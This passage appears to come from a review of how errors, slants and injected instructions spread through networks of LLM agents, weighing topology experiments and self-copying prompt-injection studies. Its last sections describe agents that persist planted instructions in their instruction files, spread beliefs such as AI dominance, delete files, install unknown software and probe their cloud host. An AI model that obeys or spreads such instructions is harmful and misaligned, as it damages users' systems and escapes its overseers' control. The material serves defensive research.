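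They also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse as work builds on it. Correcting it at step two left an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. A later correction therefore leaves more work to redo. But these averages don't show that agents resist correction, because they include work produced before the correction and would rise with delay even if every agent accepted it immediately.

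### Dense networks also spread corrections

Whether more links between agents help or harm depends partly on what information they carry. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The networks had no loops, so they could have at most 15 edges, with each agent reading every agent before it. The researchers removed edges at random until only a five-edge chain was left.

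For each network, the researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the final answer became wrong. They then took 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly, gave one agent the correct answer and checked whether the final answer became right. Because they changed only one agent's answer, any difference in the final answer came from that change or from randomness in the models.

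They summarised the results for each question in a score:

T = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> / √d<sub>i</sub>

N is the number of agents, c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if changing agent i's answer flips the final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and d<sub>i</sub> is the number of links agent i has. Dividing by √d<sub>i</sub> gives agents with more links less weight.

The score for planted errors was highest in the densest network and up to 19% lower in the chain. The score for planted correct answers was lowest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the densest network. Ordinary accuracy was highest in networks of intermediate density, which blocked some errors but still let correct answers through.

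The weighting probably makes both effects look smaller than they were. In the densest network, every agent has five links, so the score can't exceed 1/√5, or 0.45. In the chain, the two end agents have one link and the other four have two, so the maximum is 0.80. If the 19% is a relative reduction and all agents in a network are equally likely to flip the answer, the unweighted chance that a planted error flips the answer would be about 55% lower in the chain than in the densest network. The chance that a planted correct answer flips it would be about twice as high in the densest network as in the chain. These figures are rough because agents in a real chain aren't equally influential.

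Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to know which agents are accurate. They also found that networks produced by AgentPrune and AgentDropout, two automatic methods for removing links, did no better than random networks of moderate density.

The chain resisted the error best in this experiment, whereas the notice reached nearly every agent in the chains that Xie and colleagues tested. This difference probably has more to do with what the agents could check than with the shape. Every agent in the MMLU experiment saw the question, so an agent that knew the answer had a reason to reject the error. An agent that received an outdated notice might not have had a reason to reject it. The best density would therefore depend on how often agents know better than the agents they read. It may also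 be different for current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5.

### Why reach stopped rising

Niu and colleagues tested six copies of Grok 4.3 with a planted false answer, using 36 questions and three networks: a cycle in which each agent had two neighbours, a circulant graph (a ring with extra links) in which each had four, and a complete graph in which each had five. Their results seem at first to show that network density stops mattering beyond a certain point.

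On 12 of those questions, they ran the experiment until the false answer stopped spreading. By then, it had reached an average of 20% of the other agents in the cycle and 33% in each of the two denser networks.

This plateau follows from the design. Grok always went by the reliability ratings, so only the two agents whose own sources were rated lower than the false report could adopt the false answer. Each of the six agents was equally likely to be the starting point, so on average 2 × 5/6, or about 1.67, of the other five agents could adopt it, which is exactly a third.

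Both denser networks had reached every agent that could be persuaded. With more persuadable agents, or in a larger network, the complete graph might have spread the false answer to more agents than the circulant one. Niu and colleagues say that their model runs provide no evidence for a best intermediate density. The experiment was also small, with one model and only 12 questions on which the false answer finished spreading.

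### Combining answers and the factor of 17.2

In some networks, the agents doing the work have no links to each other, and a final step combines their answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this arrangement with four others. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with the same total limit on reasoning text for every arrangement. They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4.

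These numbers are easy to misread as failure rates. The average success rates show much smaller differences:

| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Published error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised, with every agent reading every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
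| Centralised, with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct links | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent. A factor of 17.2 would be impossible for failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, and a system that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If a group fails whenever at least one of its n agents makes an uncorrected error, its failure rate can be at most n times that of one agent. No team in the study had more than nine agents, so under this limit the factor could be at most nine.

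Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a "trace-level" factor. It measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the text in each run's logs. They define a separate factor for failure rates and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

Even as a measure of extra work, the 17.2 is hard to interpret. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so they couldn't have passed errors to one another. The study's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them, and they used only 58% more reasoning turns than a single agent, while the other teams used roughly 260% to 515% more. The weakness of the independent arrangement was that its final step joined the outputs without comparing them, so each agent's mistakes went straight into the result.

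The factor also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measures. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 therefore doesn't mean that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of failures.

The rates of particular kinds of error are more informative:

| Type of error | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
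| Omitted context | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Coordination failures | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Agents that compare outputs seem to catch contradictions and omissions much better than numerical errors, probably because they can spot conflicting statements by reading them but have to redo a calculation to find a wrong total. More communication didn't always improve checking. The hybrid arrangement, which used the most reasoning turns, did worse than the independent agents on numerical errors and had the most coordination failures.

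The benefits of checking also have to outweigh the extra work it creates. On financial research, which divides easily into separate questions, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents. Dividing those tasks created work that a single agent didn't need to do, and the messages between agents left them less text for reasoning.

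To observe an error spreading between agents, an experimenter has to know which agents received it directly. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses three-agent debates in which only the exposed agents have a false passage in their role descriptions. All the agents otherwise share the same instructions. If an unexposed agent repeats the false claim more often than it would without the debate, the debate is the likely cause.

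### Loops that correct errors

In the adoption model, a loop lets a claim return and grow but doesn't change the recovery rate δ. Real loops often exist to raise δ. When the Reviewer sends a draft back to the Planner, the Planner may repeat its mistake or fix it.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, each running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge can send a wrong answer back for revision. Camel has two agents that take turns to complete shopping tasks. The robustness score is the share of tasks the system originally completed that it still completes with the fault. The ranges below cover different models and, in the last row, two kinds of faulty request:

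| Planted fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |

The loop seems to help most when one agent has a bad plan or a confused role and another can still judge the result. It helps much less when the user's request is faulty, probably because the judge works from the same request, and more checking can't recover information that no agent has.

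This is only modest evidence that the loop causes the difference. The two systems do different tasks and have different roles, and a broken plan may do more damage to a program than to an answer about a table. A fairer test would run Table-Critic with and without the step that sends answers back. Jia and colleagues claim that loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear systems to collapse. This seems to refer to the gap of about 45 percentage points between the two systems for broken plans, which doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

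In another test, the researchers told an agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then planted errors in that output. MetaGPT's score fell to 0%. Table-Critic scored 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but 6.3% with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 does better on the same tasks without faults. GPT-5 followed the instruction to trust the output and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged them. A model that follows instructions more closely can therefore be a worse reviewer when those instructions are wrong.

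Links can also help without forming a loop. When the researchers removed important information from a plan, Camel's score was about 67%, while MetaGPT's stayed above 90%. MetaGPT keeps a pool of earlier messages that all its agents can read, so later agents could often find what was missing. This kind of pool can also spread errors, though it preserves the material needed to correct them.

*MAS-FIRE* compares very different systems, but a second study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, had similar results. It introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems on four kinds of task. The most resilient structure had one agent above two others that could exchange messages in both directions. Its performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. In the best case, letting agents challenge each other and adding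 an inspector to correct messages recovered 96.4% of the errors.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may share its gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning. Suppose each gets 10% of tasks wrong when working alone, and the reviewer catches an error whenever it finds the right answer itself. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of tasks, so the reviewer catches 90% of the worker's errors.

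Now suppose that on a share c of tasks, the two copies are either both right or both wrong, and on the rest their mistakes are independent. If e is the error rate of each, the chance that both are wrong is

ce + (1 − c)e<sup>2</sup>

With c at 0.5 and e at 0.1, this is 5.5%. More than half of the worker's errors now get past the reviewer, although the reviewer is as accurate as before.

Adding more copies has the same problem. If agents make mistakes independently, a majority vote among three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a larger group can bring this close to zero. If all the copies are right or wrong together on half of the tasks, a majority vote among three is wrong 6.4% of the time, and adding copies cannot bring this below 5%.

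The models that Zhang, Press and colleagues tested recognised most of their own false claims when asked about each one separately, so asking the same model to check its claims can help but still misses some errors. These are old models, and a reviewer in a pipeline, unlike the models in this test, also sees the argument built around a claim, which could make an error harder to spot.

Mixing models should help if shared mistakes are the main problem. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Those in which agents debated scored 2.0 points higher, but the researchers attribute most of this gain to the stronger model in each team. These results are weak evidence about shared errors because the mixed teams also contained weaker models. A reviewer with different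 blind spots may still be worse if it misses more errors of every kind.

The study also measured how similar the agents' outputs were. Among teams with very similar outputs, those with more similarity tended to have slightly lower success. But similar outputs don't show that agents share mistakes, because agents that are all correct also tend to agree. A better test would have the worker and the reviewer solve the same tasks separately, then compare how often both are wrong with the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

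The Grok experiment is an extreme case of shared behaviour. Every copy applied the same rule, so another copy with the same source and rating would presumably have given the same answer. Some agents rejected the false answer because they had better sources. In a pipeline built on one model, giving the reviewer its own access to the evidence may therefore help more than adding another reviewer that reads the same text.

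## Experiments on position: does centrality predict damage?

Xie and colleagues tested whether an agent's position matters by starting an error at different points in the same network. They did this in two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. The contamination rate was 100% in both when the error started at the hub, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started at a leaf.

A leaf can reach the other leaves only through the hub. If the leaves adopt nearly everything the hub sends them, the low figures mostly show how rarely the hub accepted a leaf's error and passed it on. The hub in these frameworks also assigns the work, so it sends instructions while the leaves send reports. The comparison therefore varies the agent's role as well as its position.

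### The same attacker in three positions

Abedini and colleagues separated position from role by giving all the agents the same task. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The questions covered common sense (100 questions) and choosing the right software tool (100 questions). One agent, the attacker, began with a wrong answer and kept defending it. The others first answered alone, then revised their answers after reading their neighbours' messages.

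The researchers used only questions that all the other agents got right when there was no attacker. They counted an attack as successful against an agent if it started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. These are the averages over six models:

| Attacker's position | Agents that read the attacker | Agents within reach | Attacker's share of the messages each reader receives | Attack success |
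|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 5 | All | 65% |
| Any agent in a complete graph | 5 | 5 | One fifth | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 5 | One fifth | 24% |

The number of readers doesn't explain these results. An attacker has five readers both at the hub of the star and in the complete graph, but it succeeds about twice as often at the hub. Reachability doesn't explain them either, because it is the same in all three positions. Betweenness is positive only at the hub and zero in the other two positions, so it can't explain why the attacker's success differs between those two.

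The star and the complete graph differ mainly in whether the attacker's messages compete with those of other agents. A leaf of the star receives messages only from the hub, so when the hub is the attacker, no other agent can send the leaf a correction. In the complete graph, each agent that reads the attacker's messages also receives messages from four agents that started with their own answers.

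The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents average what they read with their own starting views, accounts for this competition and predicts the same order. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with these success rates, because they measure the weight of an opinion rather than the chance of changing an answer.

Abedini and colleagues also fitted the model to the probabilities that the agents gave for each answer. When they fitted all ten rounds, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across language models and question sets. When they fitted only the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest language model, had the lowest values in both tests.

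This is good evidence that opinions in these discussions move roughly like weighted averages. But the prediction test is easier than it sounds, because the discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds and a forecast of no change after the seventh round might do well too. Each prediction also used the start of the same discussion, so the test doesn't show that the model can forecast a new group's opinions from its graph.

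The choice of model mattered at least as much as position. In runs with one fixed set of personalities and no defence, the average success rate across the three positions ranged from 9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 49% for Ministral 3 14B, a more than fivefold difference. By comparison, moving the attacker from a leaf to the hub less than tripled the success rate. Knowing the graph is enough to identify the worst position, but not to predict whether an attack from there is likely to work.

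Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made attacks less successful, but the effect was smaller when the attacker was the hub, as the theory predicts.

### Overturning a convention

Six agents are too few to show what happens when some members of a network have a hundred contacts and most have four or five. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger groups playing the naming game, in which two agents meet and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if they choose the same word and lose points if they don't. Neither word is correct, but after many meetings the whole population can settle on one as a convention.

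Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated agents using tables of model behaviour from earlier work by Flint and colleagues. The tables cover Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". An agent remembers its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the tables list how likely a model was to choose each word in a pair, and the simulated agent chooses at random with those probabilities.

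To study how a population abandons a convention, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents with memories full of agreement on one word. They then made a share of the agents committed, so that they always used the other word. For each arrangement, they searched for the critical share, the smallest share of committed agents at which the population switched in at least half of 200 runs.

They tried this on two networks in which agents had different numbers of contacts. In the more uneven one, agents had between 4 and 100 contacts, with an average of 8.6. In the more even one, they had at least 4, with an average of 4.8. The table gives the median critical share over all models, word pairs and directions of change. The last column gives a rough estimate of the committed agents' share of all agents' contacts, calculated from each network's distribution of contacts.

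| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical share of agents | Their approximate share of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| More uneven | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| More uneven | Agents with few contacts | 34.9% | 17% |
| More even | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| More even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| More even | Agents with few contacts | 15.4% | 13% |

In every condition, the critical share was lowest or tied for lowest at hubs, and highest or tied for highest among agents with few contacts. On the more uneven network, a typical takeover needed about a sixth as many agents at hubs as at random positions.

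The last column suggests that a few hubs can overturn a convention because together they speak as often as a much larger number of ordinary agents. In the main version of the game, the simulation picks a random link and the agents at both ends speak, so an agent with ten times as many contacts speaks ten times as often. Within each network, the committed agents needed about the same share of contacts to overturn the convention wherever they were. The match is between medians, so it won't hold for every model and word pair.

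A control experiment on how agreement first forms supports this explanation. Hubs usually reached a given level of agreement slightly earlier than agents with few contacts. The researchers then reshuffled all the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of contacts the same. By the time 80% of meetings had succeeded, the hubs' lead was almost the same as without reshuffling. The lead therefore seems to have come from hubs taking part in more meetings rather than from their having particular neighbours.

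If hubs have more influence because they speak more often, their advantage depends on the rule for choosing who speaks. Suppose each agent is equally likely to start a meeting and then picks one of its contacts at random. On the more uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents would then speak about 5 times as often as the agents with four or five contacts, compared with 12.6 times as often under the main rule. Committed hubs would presumably still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

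As in the experiments with six agents, position does little to predict the overall level of risk. With committed agents at random positions on the more uneven network, the median critical share ranged from 0.1% for Llama, when the established word was the one it doesn't normally settle on, to 37% for QwQ, when the established word was its usual choice. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In seven others, where committed agents were placed at positions with few contacts, it collapsed only when the whole population was committed.

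The network can also change which convention forms. In groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents where every agent could meet every other, all the runs settled on "she". When each agent had four fixed contacts, 95% of runs settled on "he". Scoring agents by degree would not have predicted this reversal, because all agents within each network had the same number of contacts.

These results are strong evidence about position in this game, but the game is simple. It has two words and agents with short memories, and neither word is correct, so no agent can reject a word as false. None of the four models is current. The behaviour tables closely reproduced games between live models, but agents in a real pipeline also read arguments and evidence. The findings probably apply better to conventions, such as which term or format agents use, than to factual errors.

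### When a hub dilutes what it reads

A committed hub in the naming game ignores what its contacts say, but an ordinary hub reads their answers, which can weaken a slant that starts at the hub. *ValueFlow* tested this by adding slanted answers to what one agent read and measuring how far the group's final answers moved. The answers concerned personal values, such as detachment from worldly concerns, and another model scored them from 0 to 10. The tests covered 144 combinations of value, network shape and position, with Qwen3-8B in every role.

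The slant had more effect when the altered agent was central and when it could reach more of the agents whose final answers counted. It had less effect when the altered agent read many others. Centrality can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect, because an agent with many readers often reads many agents too.

Counting how many agents the altered agent reads accounts for dilution at that agent but not at the agents further along, so ranking by this count can put the positions in a star network in the wrong order.

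For example, suppose five leaves answer a question, the hub reads all five answers, and each leaf then reads the hub's answer and answers again. An agent's score moves by 0.56 points for each one-point change in the average score of what it reads. This is the average *ValueFlow* gives for Qwen3-8B. (*ValueFlow* calls this number β, but it measures the size of a shift and isn't an adoption probability.)

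Now add one slanted message, one point away from the usual score, in either of two places:

| Where the slanted message goes | Shift at that agent | Shift at the hub | Shift in another leaf's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf that reads nothing else | 0.56 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| The hub, alongside the five leaves' answers | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.052 |

A slanted message does about 50% more damage to the other leaves' answers when it starts at the hub than when it starts at a leaf. It shifts the hub's answer much less than it would shift a leaf's, but the hub's answer is all that the leaves read. A leaf's answer is only one of five that the hub reads. The slanted message is one of six that the hub reads and the only one that a leaf reads, so counting only what the altered agent reads would make the leaf seem six times as harmful.

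The experiments also leave some doubt about how much dilution occurred at the altered agent. The positions reportedly ranked in the same order whether the researchers divided the final effect by the shift they intended or by the shift they achieved at that agent. If agents that read many others really moved less, some positions would probably have changed places.

The agents' instructions matter as well as the number of sources. Across the value questions, final answers shifted on average by only 11% to 21% as much as the altered agent's answers, depending on the network's shape, and by 16% in chains. But the slant persisted in a separate test, where a Planner wrote an outline, a Drafter turned it into an opinion piece and a Reviser polished it. The researchers told only the Planner to favour a certain value. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outline scored 7 for that value and the finished piece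 scored 6.9 or 7, compared with 3 or 4 without the slant.

Both results include chains of the same model, yet the slant faded when agents answered value questions and survived almost intact in the writing test. This is probably because the Drafter had to write from the outline, while an agent answering a value question could rely more on its own view. Scores in the writing test were at or near the top of the scale, so some weakening may have gone undetected. The test also covered only two values and 18 slanted runs. Even so, it shows that an agent's position in a chain is of little use for predicting transmission unless one also knows what the later agents have to do.

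Measuring how individual agents respond could help predict how much a slant affects the group. In a layered network, a slant on the value that agents responded to most lasted through many layers, while a slant on the value they responded to least quickly faded. Across six values, the individual response had a correlation of 0.76 with the average effect on the group. This is weak evidence because it covers only six values, and the rank correlation was 0.54, which could easily be due to chance.

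### When several contacts agree

An agent's response to one slanted message may not show how it responds to several. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* tested this by varying how many contacts an agent had, up to 155, and how many of them had shared a political post. Each query asked an agent running on Mistral 7B whether it would share the post too. The researchers repeated each combination 200 times.

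If 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent that responded only to the proportion of its contacts who had shared the post would have behaved the same way in both cases.

Simple contagion, in which each exposure has a separate chance of success, doesn't fit either. A 1% chance after two exposures implies about 0.5% per exposure and about 10% after twenty. The measured figures were at least twice as high.

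Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller proportion, to share the post before they were likely to share it themselves. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven had done so. For an agent with 152 contacts, the number was between 12 and 18. A graph alone therefore can't show whether having many contacts makes a hub more or less likely to share a post, because that depends on how many of those contacts share it.

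How far a post spreads also depends on the post itself. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting everybody's right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. In a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. The final reach of the other posts grew only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

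To predict a whole cascade, the researchers also had to account for repeated decisions. An agent that declined to share a post got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared it. If f(m, k) is the chance that it shares when m of its k contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, chances of 10%, 20% and 30% at one, two and three sharing contacts give a combined chance of about 50%. Measuring f(3, k) alone would miss the two earlier opportunities.

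Predictions based on these measurements closely matched simulations with 1,000 live agents on three kinds of network. On networks with strong hubs, using an average response that ignored how many contacts an agent had changed the predicted final reach by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. It made no difference on a network where every agent had the same number of contacts.

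Multiplying the average response by a factor calculated from the graph would not correct it, because the average overpredicted the spread of some posts and underpredicted that of the gun post on the sparse network. Even when the responses to two posts depended on the number of contacts to a similar degree, the errors could differ by a factor of about two on the same network.

The close match between predictions and simulations is less impressive because the live agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers that the researchers had already tested. Agents that remember earlier messages or read the arguments behind them would be harder to predict. The study also used one small model, four posts and a prompt instructing agents to maximise engagement. The first sharers were always chosen at random, so the experiment didn't directly test whether starting at a hub does more damage.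 It gives stronger evidence against predicting cascades from the graph alone, because those predictions were wrong even in this simple setting.

### When position is enough

Position is a good guide to how much damage an agent can cause when a developer is comparing agents within one network and they have similar models, roles and access to evidence. It is then most useful to know how many agents read each agent's output and what else those readers receive. In a large network where every contact counts equally, the number of contacts each agent has may be enough.

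Roles often differ in real pipelines, and this can change the ranking itself. Suppose an orchestrator exchanges messages with five Workers, who have no links to each other. Let β<sub>down</sub> be the chance that a Worker adopts the orchestrator's error, and β<sub>up</sub> the chance that the orchestrator adopts a Worker's error. If each message has one chance to spread the error and nobody corrects it, the expected numbers of other agents that adopt it are

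Starting at the orchestrator: 5β<sub>down</sub>

Starting at one Worker: β<sub>up</sub>(1 + 4β<sub>down</sub>)

If the Workers usually trust the orchestrator but the orchestrator checks their reports, β<sub>down</sub> might be 0.9 and β<sub>up</sub> 0.2. An error then spreads to an average of 4.5 other agents if it starts at the orchestrator and 0.92 if it starts at a Worker. If the Workers check their instructions against good sources and the orchestrator accepts reports without checking, the two values might be reversed, and the averages become 1 from the orchestrator and 1.62 from a Worker. The worst place for an error to start has moved from the hub to a leaf, although the graph is the same.

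A developer can estimate both probabilities by planting errors on one link in each direction and counting how often the receiving agent adopts them. Testing takes more queries if agents respond to how many sources agree. It took about two million queries per post when agents had up to 155 contacts. In a team of six, an agent reads at most five others, so testing each number of agreeing sources from one to five with 200 queries would take 1,000 queries per claim.

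## Experiments on instructions that copy themselves

A planted error reaches later agents because they build on the work they receive. An ordinary injected instruction may stop at the agent that obeys it. A self-copying instruction also includes a command to pass it on, so every agent that obeys it can spread it to others.

### Four steps to the next agent

Suppose a supplier's web page in the printer example contains a self-copying instruction. To spread it, an agent has to read it, obey it and copy it somewhere another agent will read it. If the software clears the agent's context between jobs, the agent also has to save the instruction somewhere that it will read later.

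If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the instruction passes from one agent to the next about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Reliably blocking any one step stops the instruction from spreading.

Saving an instruction matters most for agents that run for weeks. They often keep notes in files and load some of those files at the start of every session, so an instruction in such a file can outlast the conversation that delivered it.

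### The first demonstrations

Two studies from 2024, *Agent Smith* and *Prompt Infection*, were early demonstrations of attacks that copy themselves between agents. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, *Agent Smith* put a manipulated image into one simulated agent's memory and the image spread as agents met in pairs, while *Prompt Infection* used text that replicated between communicating agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that such attacks relied on memory systems that stored incoming material word for word. Because the system did the copying, no agent had to decide that the material was worth passing on.

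Since then, agents have gained more ways to copy instructions themselves. Those that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, can message other agents and edit the files that shape their behaviour. However, some newer models recognise self-copying instructions and refuse to help.

### A coding team of six

Papadopoulos and colleagues first studied six agents working on a software project, who took tasks from a queue, shared files and could message each other. The researchers gave one agent standing instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. After 30 turns, the other five learned that their contexts would soon be cleared and had a last chance to write in their private memory files. An agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the belief.

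Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two, that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people, were harmful. The researchers searched for wordings that spread well, so the results show what a successful instruction can do rather than how a typical one would perform.

The harmless beliefs generally spread better. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The AI welfare belief spread among agents running every model except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents didn't record it in memory. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability, so the measure can miss beliefs that agents discuss but don't record.

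In 20 trials of the AI dominance belief with Gemini 3 Flash, infected agents often altered start-up files or wrote code to spread the text. The most serious action, probing the cloud service that hosted them, happened in one trial. Agents also commonly discussed converting or excluding teammates that hadn't joined, even in conversations between two agents that had both started out uninfected.

In a second layout, the original agent could message only one teammate, which could message the other four. Adoption was much lower. Some drop is inevitable, because four agents can now get the belief only through the fifth. If each agent had a 50% chance of adopting the belief from a single source, an average of 2.5 teammates would adopt it when messaged directly, compared with 1.5 when it went through the intermediary.

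The instruction often failed at the second hop, where the intermediary had to spread it. Unlike the original agent, the intermediary had coding tasks as well. The researchers had also chosen the wordings for their success in the fully connected team, where persuading direct contacts matters more than recruiting new spreaders. The result is good evidence that a second hop is difficult for such instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

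### Pairs of agents with cleared contexts

To test longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs. Each agent had its own computer and ten turns to act and exchange messages. After every meeting, the software cleared the infected agents' contexts but kept their files before those agents met fresh ones. One of each agent's files was an instruction file that described its character and goals. The agent could rewrite this file, and the software loaded it at the start of every session.

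The share of fresh agents infected at each hop estimates p, the chance that one meeting passes the instruction on. An infected agent that meets n fresh agents infects np of them on average, so spread tends to grow when np, the reproduction number, exceeds 1. For that to happen, each infected agent must meet more than two fresh agents if p is 0.5, or more than ten if p is 0.1.

Even above that level, an outbreak can die out by chance. With three contacts and p at 0.5, an outbreak that starts with a single agent dies out about 24% of the time.

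The researchers tried four instructions that required an action as well as copying: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly marking files in a code repository, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source. After a small drop at the second hop, average infection rates stayed roughly constant. The published failure rates make it possible to separate passing the instruction on from persuading the next agent:

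| Where the infected agent kept the instruction | Tried to pass it on | Fresh agent adopted it, if the infected agent tried | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the researchers | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction file, written there by the agent | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| Other files only | 32% | 53% | 17% |

Agents were much more likely to try to spread the instruction if they had saved it in their instruction file. Those that kept it only in other files often overlooked or dismissed it in their next session. Among agents infected by other agents, 88% had it in their instruction file and 12% only elsewhere, so the average success rate was about 50%. For the instruction to spread, each infected agent would therefore need slightly under two contacts on average, or about six if agents kept it only in other files.

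These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The wordings were the most successful ones found in a search, mostly tuned to Claude Haiku 4.5, and when the agents ran, they had little to do except talk to the one other agent they could reach.

### The content changes but the copying continues

Beliefs could also survive ten hops, though not always in their original form. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked infected agents questions designed to reveal the original belief and scored the answers from 0 to 2. For some wordings, this score fell steadily while the infection rate did not. A claim that AI agents depend on American technology became a claim that they depend on the type of computer system they were using. A call for AI rights was reduced to the idea that each agent should acknowledge the next.

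Chains of paraphrasing also change a text's content, but here the chain can continue without the political claim as long as each agent keeps the request to pass the message on. The steady infection rate partly reflects this, because an agent counted as infected if its files contained anything likely to make it spread a message, even if the message had changed.

Drift makes detection harder because a filter that searches for the original claim may miss later versions. Instructions that agents copied word for word kept their content much better, but a filter could search for their fixed text.

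### Which agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the four action instructions. Even when the researchers put one in Sonnet's own instruction file, Sonnet removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so general ability is a poor predictor of resistance.

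A model that resisted one kind of content didn't always resist another. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both rejected the belief in AI dominance. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed on none of the harmful beliefs in the paired meetings, yet it carried out and passed on all four actions, including deleting files. An agent can refuse harmful content only if it recognises the harm, which may be easier with an extreme belief than with what looks like a routine computer task.

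Agents with work to do spread the instructions less, mostly because infected agents focused on their tasks and didn't mention the instructions. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced spread, apparently because they trusted the messages less. Giving agents a detailed personality did not reliably protect them.

The most effective measure was to end the instruction file with a short warning that some ideas promote their own spread and that agents should refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the four actions spread among agents with this warning. In some meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to rewrite its file, which counts as recovery in the spread equations.

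Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 wordings meant to defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop, and the best one they report spread one hop about 5% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the warning works against instructions that openly ask agents to copy them, since the warning describes those, but weaker evidence that it works against subtler ones. In *AgentWorm*, the most detailed of three warnings only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Those warnings told agents to distrust outside content and protect their settings, but didn't mention self-copying. The models and routes of infection also differed, so the two studies don't show whether the wording of the warnings explains the difference in results.

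### Little sign of spread on Moltbook

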